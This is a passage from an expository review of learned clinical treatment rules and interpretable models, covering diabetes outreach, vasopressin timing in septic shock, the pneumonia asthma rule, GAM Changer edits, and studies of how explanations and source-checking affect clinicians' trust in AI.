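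Simulation doesn't require a readable selection rule, because the simulated participants are built from records of people's situations, the programme's choices and the outcomes, which an opaque algorithm can also supply. Records from randomised choices are especially useful. People must still be able to read and question the simulation's assumptions. If a chance pattern from the old trial is built into the simulated participants, an algorithm that exploits it will look better than it is. Varying the assumptions reduces this risk, but only if the relevant assumption is among those varied.

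The procedure requires at least someone who runs the trial, a specialist in the health problem and a data scientist. The design record of DIAMANTE, a text-message programme that encourages physical activity, lists nine recurring challenges that clinicians, health researchers and data scientists faced in designing the algorithm together. Gonzalez and colleagues likewise published the problems they met in the salt-reduction trial as a template for other teams. Both records are useful to designers, but neither includes a test of whether a more readable algorithm would have made the work easier or the result better.

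### Choosing which diabetes patients to contact

Clinicians' knowledge had a more direct role in a project on type 1 diabetes. Patients wore a sensor that measured their glucose every five minutes. Because clinicians could not review everyone, a platform called TIDE used simple thresholds to select patients for review, typically every week. Clinicians then messaged those who needed advice, such as a change in insulin dose.

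In *Learning Explainable Treatment Policies with Clinician-Informed Representations*, Ferstad, Fox and colleagues (2024) used data from 281 patients in three trials, with an average age of about 13, to learn whom to contact and what kind of message to send. They compared selection rules built on two kinds of description.

| What the rule describes | Black-box description | Clinician-informed description |
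|---|---|---|
| The patient | Two weeks of glucose readings (4,032 numbers), which software reduces to eight or four numbers without a clinical meaning | Time in the target range, time too low, average glucose, recent changes and use of an insulin pump |
| The message | Software turns the text into 728 numbers and sorts messages into four clusters | Advice about high glucose, low glucose, both, or something else |

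A language model labelled the messages for the clinician-informed version. One printed example suggests that the labels were imperfect. The message only reports an average glucose of 390 and very little time in range, but the model labelled it as recommending a change to long-acting insulin. Similar errors about whether a message concerns high or low glucose would put messages in the wrong category, even though the category names are easy to understand.

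The rule estimates how much each kind of message would help each patient:

τ(*s*, *a*) = ρ(*s*, *a*) − ρ(*s*, 0)

Here ρ(*s*, *a*) is the expected change in time in range over the next week for a patient in state *s* who gets message *a*, and ρ(*s*, 0) is the expected change without a message. The rule finds the best message for each patient, ranks patients by the expected benefit, and selects as many as the clinic can contact. The main results assume that the clinic can contact a quarter of its patients.

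Estimating this benefit from past records is difficult because clinicians tend to contact patients after a bad week, and glucose control often recovers then even without a message. Comparing contacted patients with the rest would attribute some of that recovery to the messages. Ferstad and colleagues used a doubly robust estimate, which, like the method for learning decision lists, combines a model of outcomes with a model of who gets which treatment.

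Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of getting a message, and the outcome model predicts that their time in range will rise by 5 percentage points with the message and 2 without it. The starting estimate of the benefit is therefore 3 points. If the patient gets the message and improves by 9 points, the method adds (9 − 5) / 0.5 = 8, for a score of 11. If the patient gets no message and improves by 9 points, it subtracts (9 − 2) / 0.5 = 14, for a score of −11. Scores for individual patients are therefore erratic, but their average over many observations can still be accurate.

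The best rule used the clinician-informed descriptions of both patients and messages. Among 95 patients whose data were not used to build or choose it, the estimated benefit was 6.6 percentage points of time in range (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 7.6). This is roughly an extra hour and a half a day in the target range during the following week, averaged over the patients the rule would select for contact. Most rules built on black-box descriptions did no better than contacting patients at random.

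Gaps in the records can still bias the estimate. If a clinician wrote to a patient after learning that an illness had caused the bad week, the patient might have recovered without help, and the records would not show why. Ferstad and colleagues adjusted for the information that TIDE showed to clinicians, but acknowledge that unmeasured influences may remain. Random choice is also a weak comparison, because a clinic would want to know whether the learned rule beats the simple thresholds it already uses.

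Readability may not explain the clinician-informed rules' advantage either. The researchers built the rules from only 91 patients' data, which is very little for learning from thousands of glucose readings. Clinicians had made the problem much easier by identifying a few useful summaries. Ferstad and colleagues suggest that automatic descriptions of messages might work better with more data but would still be hard to interpret.

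Readable descriptions did help the researchers check the result. They plotted the estimated benefit against patients' characteristics. The clinician-informed rule gave priority to patients with little time in range, a large recent drop, high average glucose or no insulin pump, in line with clinical guidance. Rules built on black-box descriptions favoured patients with more time in range and lower average glucose. A diabetes specialist could use these plots to reject such a rule without knowing how it worked. However, the plots are closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a readable rule, because they show only how the predictions vary with each characteristic.

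Ferstad and colleagues would recommend only rules that agree with clinical best practice, partly because clinicians would be unlikely to adopt others. This is a sensible safeguard when the evidence comes from past records, but it would also lead them to reject surprising patterns that are true. Learning something that is not already in the guidelines is one of the main reasons to inspect patterns. They have not tested the learned rule on patients, and they note that estimating its long-term effects would require a randomised trial or further assumptions.

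*Smart Start* (Ferstad, Prahalad and colleagues, 2024) used pilot data to redesign an intervention before a trial. It compared possible designs using natural variation in which patients were eligible for remote monitoring. The design it identified had twice the estimated effect of the unoptimised one.

A redesign can raise an intervention's average effect without helping any individual more. Suppose half the patients gain 6 points from an intervention and the other half gain nothing. Offering it only to those who benefit raises the average gain among those offered it from 3 points to 6. This saves clinicians' time and makes a trial more likely to detect an effect. If the variation in outcomes stays the same, doubling the effect cuts the required number of participants to about a quarter. However, pilot data tend to exaggerate the advantage of whichever of several designs performed best, so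 a team that relied on the doubled estimate could recruit too few people.

### A suggested rule for septic shock

Ordinary hospital records can also suggest a new treatment rule. In septic shock, an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually raise it with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but they disagree about when to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to look for the best time, with records from 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. The researchers trained the model on 3,608 of these patients and evaluated it on the rest, according to a summary from the European intensive care society (ESICM, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025).

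The model's recommendations differed from what doctors had done, as figures in a review by Lesnick show.

| | Model's recommendation | Doctors' practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive vasopressin | 87% | 31% |
| Median time from the start of shock | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Norepinephrine dose when vasopressin starts (µg/kg/min) | 0.20 | 0.37 |

A doctor can understand this pattern without understanding the model. It suggests giving vasopressin to more patients and starting it earlier, while they are on a lower dose of norepinephrine. The largest difference is in how many patients get the drug, while the timing differs by only an hour.

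Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of the other patients died, this would correspond to a death rate of about 35% among those whose treatment matched. However, their doctors had happened to choose what the model would have recommended, without following the model.

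Those doctors may have had good reasons. The percentages in the table imply that at least 56% of patients did not get vasopressin when the model would have recommended it. Some of these patients might have been dying of another illness, with families who had decided against more treatment, and so been more likely to die for reasons unrelated to vasopressin. The researchers could adjust for such differences only as far as the records captured them.

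*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated learned treatment rules for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. The apparent improvements came mostly from analyses that did not remove the influence of patients' prognosis from the outcome, and they shrank when the researchers removed it. A lower death rate among patients who happened to get the recommended treatment is therefore weak evidence for changing practice. The study doesn't show that the vasopressin rule is wrong, because it involved different drugs and patients.

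Specialists reacted cautiously. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Lesnick found the results interesting but would not change practice without better data. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a blog post from the critical care society SCCM, emphasises the severity of shock over fixed time limits but says starting early may be reasonable for some patients. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings. A trial that randomised patients to the suggested rule or usual care could provide the missing evidence, even if nobody could tell how the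 model had arrived at the rule.

### Improving a design by rapid randomised testing

A health system can also improve an intervention without using selection patterns. For example, to get more patients to book a screening appointment, it can write two versions of the invitation letter, randomly assign patients to get one or the other, and count the bookings a month later. It then keeps the better version and tests it against a new one. The same method works for alerts to doctors, although the health system may need to randomise by doctor or clinic so that no doctor sees both versions.

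Unlike in the vasopressin study, patients are randomised, so the groups are comparable and the test measures the effect of the change directly. Nobody needs to know why one letter works better, and a person or a language model could have written either version. But such tests need many patients. If 10% of patients book after the old letter and 12% after the new one, the health system would need about 3,800 patients per letter for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large health system might send that many letters in a few weeks, but a trial the size of Oralytics would be too small to detect this difference in bookings.

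Comparing two letters also shows only which works better on average. Learning whether older patients prefer one and younger patients the other would take far more data, as with moderators in micro-randomised trials. Selection patterns could suggest which differences are worth testing. A randomised test could then help keep the health system from acting on a false pattern.

Rapid testing also depends on choosing the right thing to vary. If the Oralytics team had tested two wordings of its prompts in 2023, it might have found little difference only because many people had already brushed by the time they could read either one, and concluded that wording didn't matter.

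## Whether clinicians can find and correct faults in a model they can read

To use a programme's records to improve it, a clinician must read them correctly, notice when something is wrong and choose a sensible correction. Researchers have mostly studied these skills with models that predict a patient's risk, not rules that choose an intervention. Risk models are probably easier to check, because doctors already know a lot about what makes patients sicker.

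### Models built from curves

Much of this research uses generalised additive models, in which each feature of a patient makes a separate contribution to the prediction. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) gives the general form:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

The *x* terms are features such as age and temperature. Each *f* is a shape function, which turns one feature's value into a score and can be plotted as a curve. β₀ is the baseline, and *g* puts the expected outcome on a scale where adding scores makes sense. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, this scale is usually log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).

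A shape function can stay flat until age 50, climb for a few decades and then level off, whereas a rule with a single weight for each feature can only represent straight lines. People can also change one shape function without altering the others.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Suppose the average risk of death is 10%, which is −2.2 in log odds. In their model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. For an 86-year-old with such a fever whose other features add nothing, the total is about −0.85, a 30% risk.

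They also included ten interactions between pairs of features, out of 1,035 possible pairs, and plotted each as a heat map. This gave 56 plots in all. The model had an AUC of 0.857, meaning it would rank a random patient who died above a random survivor about 86% of the time. A random forest, an opaque model, scored 0.846, and logistic regression scored 0.843. The readable model was no less accurate than either of them here, though the differences are small.

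### The asthma rule

The best-known fault in a clinical model was found in the mid-1990s. A US project was comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system learned rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

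The modellers asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors thought it was probably a real pattern in the data, according to Caruana's account for the AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide admissions might therefore have sent home people who needed that care to survive.

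The team could have repaired the neural networks, for instance by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but it decided against using them because it could not tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct this by changing the asthma weight from negative to zero or positive.

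Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues' additive model learned the same pattern from the same project's data, and its plot for asthma showed it. Other plots showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. Researchers on the 1990s project had not recognised those two patterns, although they also had readable models.

Clinicians can see that a score is wrong without knowing the right value. The asthma score should clearly not be negative, but most of the asthma patients in the records received intensive care, so the records cannot show how high their risk would be without it. Removing asthma from the model and retraining could also hide the problem. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature changes the curves of features correlated with it, so wheezing or chronic lung disease might absorb part of the asthma effect.

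### Letting doctors redraw the curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for making such repairs without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, set it to zero, or make it only rise or only fall. Two physicians on the research team used GAM Changer to revise the pneumonia model and a model of sepsis in children. The sepsis model used 26,564 patients' records to predict who received sepsis treatment. The table lists some of the changes.

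| Model and feature | What looked wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, temperature | Risk peaked at about 96°F, above the risk at 95°F | A straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
| Sepsis, temperature | Risk dipped between 103 and 104°F | Flattened |
| Sepsis, breathing rate | Risk went up and down as breathing got faster than normal | No decreases allowed from 7 to 40 breaths a minute above normal |
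| Sepsis, systolic blood pressure | Risk fell when pressure was more than 15 mmHg below normal | Held at the higher level |
| Pneumonia, age | Risk dropped sharply after 100 | Set to the level for slightly younger patients |
| Pneumonia, age | Risk jumped between 86 and 87 | A straight line from 81 to 87 |
| Pneumonia, asthma | Asthma lowered risk | Effect set to zero |

The change to breathing rate drew on clinical knowledge that a statistician might lack. The team removed only the dips and kept a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal, because many children in that range have bronchiolitis or asthma and probably don't need treatment for sepsis. A straight line would have looked tidier, but it would have removed the plateau.

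Some of the changes were value judgements. Most of the very low blood pressure readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician preferred to score them as high risk, because missing a child with sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that doctors screening for prostate cancer might make the opposite choice, since false alarms do more harm there.

The measurements are weak evidence of whether the models improved. Raising the predicted risk for patients over 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000 patients, or two patients. The tool also showed that the 28 patients affected were disproportionately women. These were useful checks for accidental damage, but the sample came from the model's training data. Wang and colleagues planned to follow the revised sepsis model in a large hospital, but did not report how either revised model performed on new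 patients.

A good repair could make a model score worse in an ordinary test on new patients. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, estimate that asthma reduces the odds of death in the pneumonia data by about 20%. If the average risk is 11%, an otherwise average patient with asthma has a risk of about 9%. New patients with asthma would still go to intensive care, and about 9% of them would die. The repaired model predicts 11%, so it would look less accurate than the original, although it would be safer for deciding whom to admit.

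Removing a random bump, by contrast, should leave the model predicting at least as well for new patients. One data scientist told Wang and colleagues that removing small bumps and forcing curves to only rise or only fall had improved accuracy in deployment, but this is a single recollection from finance rather than medicine.

The closest clinical evidence comes from Hegselmann and colleagues (2022), who built an additive model to predict which patients would return to intensive care within three days. Doctors inspected each part of the model and removed those they found problematic. The final model, with 67 features, performed as well as state-of-the-art black-box models on past records, but this comparison cannot show whether the doctors' changes raised or lowered its accuracy.

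Experts can also constrain a model before training instead of correcting it afterward. *ParamBoost* (2026) describes additive models that allow this. Much simpler versions of these models often predicted at least as well as complex ones, but the tests used general benchmarks and did not involve clinicians.

### How well people read the curves

Doctors outside the modelling team can mostly read such curves. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) showed 12 doctors at a German hospital a ten-minute video and eight plots from a model of death in intensive care. The doctors judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the plots correctly, and typically felt "certain" that they understood the plots. Guessing would get half right, so someone who knew about two-thirds of the answers and guessed the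 rest would also score 83%.

The doctors agreed much less about what to do. The researchers chose four plots that fitted medical knowledge and four that contradicted it, and asked whether each belonged in the final model. The doctors disagreed on which ones to exclude, so a repaired model may depend heavily on who repaired it. The seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model were similarly divided. Five thought one rising section of a curve made sense, but two of those five flattened it anyway, one deliberately kept it, and another wanted to ask a finance expert first.

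Complicated plots are harder to read. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues found that odd shapes, weak signals and outliers hindered the doctors. For *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues had 57 people rate how mentally demanding plots were, with 144 plots in all. They could predict the mental effort from the number of peaks and troughs in a curve.

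But simplifying a model can reduce its accuracy. The intensive care model had an AUC of 0.872 with 714 features, but 0.850 in the 34-feature version prepared for the doctors. Some hospitals would use far more than 34 features. Caruana and colleagues built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms, and instead of examining every plot, they showed the six largest contributions to the prediction for each of three patients. An error like the asthma rule could easily go unnoticed among thousands of curves.

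The fitting method also affects which faults clinicians can see. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that equally accurate additive models can learn different or even contradictory patterns from the same data. Models that used only a few variables could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. A curve may look smooth and plausible to a doctor only because the model smoothed out the signs of a problem.

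### Experiments in which clear models made errors harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people correct more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. They recruited 3,800 laypeople online to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned people to a model with two or eight features and with visible or hidden coefficients. A fifth group had no model. The four versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in estimates between the groups with a model came from how the researchers presented it.

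The model had a flaw that a careful reader could find, which was that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced, and measured how far people's estimates departed from the model's prediction.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
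|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the error less (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | People corrected the error less (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No detectable difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Without the warning, people corrected the error less (p < 0.001); with it, no detectable difference (p = 0.996) |

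Seeing the coefficients helped people predict the output of the two-feature model. But for ordinary apartments, these people followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. Following the predictions more closely would have improved their estimates.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, because a simple warning removed the disadvantage. The third is also consistent with it, since people had to look at each apartment before they saw the model.

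The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, so doctors working on real cases might behave differently. The participants also had to catch a bad prediction, which is closer to judging advice about one patient than to repairing a model. The researchers used the coefficients to work out which apartments would fool the model, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. Readable coefficients therefore helped the researchers find flaws in the model, although they hindered participants who were pricing apartments. A clinician reviewing a programme's selection pattern is doing something closer to the researchers' task.

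Even data scientists often miss faults in models, though. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income, along with six common problems to uncover. Six used an additive model, and five used SHAP, a post-hoc method that scores how much each feature contributed to an opaque model's prediction. On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of doubt counted as noticing. They rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

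One problem imitated a common way of filling in missing data. The researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, so predicted income spiked at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One who saw the spike on an additive model's plot said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those using additive models read the plots more accurately than those using SHAP. About half saw plots with feature names rearranged so that the least important features looked the most important. They had less confidence in the model but were not detectably more likely to voice suspicions or less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two-thirds considered the model ready to deploy.

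The spike at 38 was as visible as the asthma rule, so visibility cannot explain why the pneumonia team caught its problem and most of these participants did not. In the pneumonia project, a modeller noticed one short rule that contradicted common knowledge and took it to doctors who could explain it. In the GAM Changer sessions, doctors and modellers also went through particular curves together. Kaur and colleagues' participants worked alone, with no expert on the data to consult. These examples suggest that a clinician would do better with a few plots, a colleague who knows the model and an explicit instruction to look for faults, though none of the studies compared such a team with a clinician working alone.

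### When the strange part of the curve is the discovery

Lengerich and colleagues fitted additive models to several decades of intensive care records from one Boston hospital and treated odd risk curves as clues about medical care. High creatinine in the blood is a sign of kidney trouble, and a standard risk score always assigns more risk to higher levels. In the most recent records, though, the risk of death was highest at 3–5 mg/dL and fell above that. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rose sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL.

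A doctor using GAM Changer might well hold the curve flat from its peak, as the team did for pneumonia patients over 100. That would be sensible for a model used to decide who needs attention, since the sickest patients may look safe only because they get dialysis. But Lengerich and colleagues raise the possibility that patients with moderately raised creatinine would also benefit from treatment, and flattening the curve would remove the evidence for this.

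The curve alone can't show that they are right. Some people with very high creatinine have been on dialysis for years and may be less acutely ill than people whose kidneys have just failed. Giving dialysis to more patients would also expose more of them to its risks. Lengerich and colleagues say prospective studies would have to establish whether the treatment thresholds cause the difference in deaths.

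Their software searches for such patterns automatically. It looks for sudden jumps by comparing how well a curve fits the data before and after the section with the jump is straightened. It also looks for places where a rising curve turns downward, but it ignores dips because a low point in the middle of a curve often marks the healthy range. A list of suspicious places could help clinicians as the warning helped people pricing apartments, but the researchers did not test this.

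Other oddities come from how hospitals record data. In the pneumonia records, someone had coded every heart rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute as zero, meaning normal. The dataset therefore has no readings in that range, and the flat curve there does not show that heart rate makes no difference. Redrawing the curve would not supply the missing information.

Whether a pattern is a fault can also depend on who uses the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as good for health insurers but unsafe for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients with asthma will die under the care they usually get, and the original model predicts this correctly. The original is therefore worth keeping alongside any repaired version. GAM Changer does this by saving every change, with a note of the reason, so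 that someone can later undo it.

Clinicians have fewer firm expectations against which to check the selection rules of behavioural programmes. Any doctor would question a claim that asthma protects people from pneumonia, but clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether warnings suit people with little confidence, and none would have strong grounds for editing such a rule. The late toothbrushing prompts were easier to recognise as a fault because doing so required no theory of motivation.

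## What explanations do to clinicians' stated trust

Clinicians may trust a programme more because they can see its reasons, even when they can't judge whether the reasons are good. Researchers have studied this mostly with post-hoc explanations of advice about a single patient. Explanations raise questionnaire scores for trust more often than not, but the gain varies a lot, and some studies could not have detected one.

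### What the reviews add up to

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles for *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* and found only ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) drew on far more studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, but they covered only medical imaging.

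| | Rosenbacke and colleagues | Ud Din and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search date | March 2023 | November 2025 |
| Studies that measured trust | 10 | 33 |
| Trust rose | 5 | 24 |
| Mixed, for example depending on the type of explanation | 2 | 7 |
| No effect | 3 (one of them arguably inconclusive) | 1 |
| Trust fell | 0 | 1 |

These counts give a study of two physicians the same weight as a study of 223, both in the first column, and they combine very different kinds of evidence. The largest study in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it, but a physician who likes AI may well rate both highly. In a study of pathologists, 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed, but people are often poor judges of what changed their minds.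 The counts include both studies as evidence that trust rose. By contrast, 223 doctors who read X-rays with or without marks showing what the AI had found reported little or no difference in trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten studies.

The newer review has similar weaknesses. Of its 51 studies, not all of which measured trust, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer. Twenty were purely descriptive, with clinicians rating explanations without any comparison. Clinicians who rate their trust in an AI with a heat map at 4 out of 5 might have given the same rating without the heat map. In the one study where trust fell, radiologists were asked to use explanations of prostate scans that located the lesions poorly, so their loss of trust was reasonable.

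A bigger limitation for the exercise programme is that few of these studies used a model that clinicians could read directly. Ud Din and colleagues classify 37 of the 51 as using methods that score or highlight parts of the input, such as heat maps. Only four used models that are interpretable in themselves, and one used rules. Even a reliable finding that heat maps raise trust would be weak evidence about how a list of a bandit's coefficients would affect it.

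The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies of AI users in general and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared).

The narrow interval applies to the average correlation and doesn't show how much the studies differ. Atf and Lewis estimate the between-study variance of the true correlation at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of similar studies would have one between about 0.01 and 0.38, so the relationship for a new system could be anywhere from almost zero to moderate. The average is also hard to interpret because 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through methods such as interviews and observation, which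 don't naturally produce correlations. Nor does a correlation show that adding an explanation would raise trust.

Some of the variation may be a good sign. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. In a study of a poor system, trust could therefore fall because the explanations worked. There were exceptions, including cases where explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, so interpreting a rise or fall in trust requires considering the quality of the system.

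### Feature scores and medical reasons

The type of explanation matters a good deal. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about fictional patients, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their decisions. The recommendation came alone, with SHAP scores showing how much each feature had influenced it, or with both SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. The researchers varied the order so that practice or tiredness would not favour one form.

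| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (8 to 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Weight of advice (usually 0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The study's supplement reports trust, satisfaction and weight of advice separately for faculty, fellows and residents. The table combines the three groups' results using group sizes of 11, 9 and 43, respectively, inferred from the usability scores.

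Weight of advice measures how far people move toward a recommendation. If a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the AI recommends four, and the doctor settles on three, the weight is 0.5. It measures reliance rather than trust, and a higher value is better only when the advice is good.

SHAP scores raised trust by about three points, and the clinical interpretation added about two more. Clinicians' average agreement that they would like to use the system frequently also rose, from 2.97 out of 5 to 3.63 with SHAP scores and 4.08 with the clinical interpretation added. Their ratings of unnecessary complexity stayed just below 2 throughout, so the extra material did not deter them.

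The SHAP scores' contribution to the best result is less clear. No version gave the clinical interpretation without them, so clinicians might have been just as trusting if they had not seen the scores. An interpretation in medical language can also persuade people by giving good reasons for a decision, whether or not the model used those reasons.

This matters for the choice between a bandit and a language model. A language model that selects a behaviour change technique can easily write a fluent clinical justification for it, as the one in the exercise study was required to do. A bandit's coefficients look more like SHAP scores. If clinicians' trust depends mainly on whether an explanation sounds like medicine, they could well trust the opaque language model more than the readable bandit. A team could add a clinical interpretation to the bandit's record, but someone would have to write it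 and check that it matched the rule.

Trust and reliance did not always rise together either. The table shows two groups of clinicians from the same experiment.

| Department and measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical: trust | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| Surgical: weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency: trust | 24.5 | 29.3 | 31.4 |
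| Emergency: weight of advice | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Trust rose by about six or seven points among both emergency and surgical clinicians. The emergency clinicians also moved much closer to the AI's advice, while the change among surgical clinicians was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.67). These groups were small, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Still, the surgical clinicians' decisions changed less than one would have expected from their trust scores alone.

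### Explanations that clinicians can check

Clinicians can also judge a recommendation by checking it against medical sources, without knowing how the model produced it. Atomic fact-checking makes this easier by splitting the recommendation into separate claims and linking each to a passage in a guideline. For example, if an AI recommends a drug because a tumour has a certain mutation, an oncologist could check separately whether the guideline recommends the drug for tumours with that mutation and whether the proposed dose is standard.

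*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings of cancer treatment recommendations. With atomic fact-checking, the share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect size was 0.94 standard deviations, so if trust follows a bell curve, the average clinician with fact-checking was more trusting than about 83% of clinicians at baseline. More traditional ways of making the AI transparent had effects of 0.25 to 0.50, which would put the average clinician above about 60% to 69% of clinicians at baseline.

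This effect seems much larger than that of most explanations, and the trial was much larger than most in the reviews. The comparison with traditional transparency is particularly useful because it shows that fact-checking did better than other ways of explaining a recommendation, not just better than no explanation. But whether trust of 66.5% is appropriate depends on how many of the recommendations are sound, and it would be too high if half of them were wrong. A link to a real guideline could also reassure a clinician about a recommendation that quotes the guideline correctly but applies it to the wrong patient.

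*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller evaluation of UroBot, a urology chatbot that cites references in its answers and previews the source text. Clinicians rated UroBot higher than conventional language models for trust and for how easily they could verify its answers. The evaluation used only ten cases. UroBot's citations were also more precise, so some of the extra trust may reflect better answers.

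Better explanations are especially hard to separate from better answers when the AI looks things up as it works. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to judge AI answers to 315 cases from sources such as medical exams and textbooks. Some answers came from a version of OpenAI's o3 model that could use tools, such as literature search, and showed the physicians how it used them. Others came from o3 without tools, or from GPT-4o, which showed no reasoning.

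The physicians preferred the reasoning with tools in 265 cases (84%). When they ranked the three final recommendations by willingness to adopt them, they put the version with tools first in 49% of cases, the version without tools in 32%, and GPT-4o in 19%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the physicians chose between two sets of reasoning but three recommendations. Even so, they were evidently much more impressed by the visible steps than by the conclusions. They also sometimes ranked wrong recommendations first.

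The study can't show that visibility caused the preference, because the tools also changed the answers. In one example, a woman with poorly controlled asthma has a very fast heartbeat. The version without tools recommends adenosine, the usual first choice. The version with tools finds a guideline warning that adenosine is dangerous for people with asthma, and recommends verapamil instead. A physician would be right to prefer the second answer even if the search had been hidden. To isolate the effect of visibility, Yan and colleagues needed to show physicians the same answer with and without the steps behind it. Three physicians are also too few to represent the profession, however many cases they judge.

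Checking sources works well in oncology because detailed guidelines exist. An exercise programme offers much less to check. A loss-framed message might state that inactivity raises the risk of heart disease, which a clinician could verify. But guidelines are unlikely to specify whether a student who slept badly before an exam should get that warning or a comparison with other students. Checking sources, the method with the largest measured effect on trust, could therefore confirm a message's claims but not whether it was the right message to send.

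### When more explanation does not help

In Adams and colleagues' trial, trust rose step by step as the traditional methods offered more transparency. But more detailed explanations had no significant effect on trust in a breast-cancer study that Ud Din and colleagues rate as one of the few with a low risk of bias. The study gave 28 clinicians several versions of a system, from a simple one to ones with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the system harder to understand, and the clinicians' diagnoses got worse, so the simplest version did best overall.

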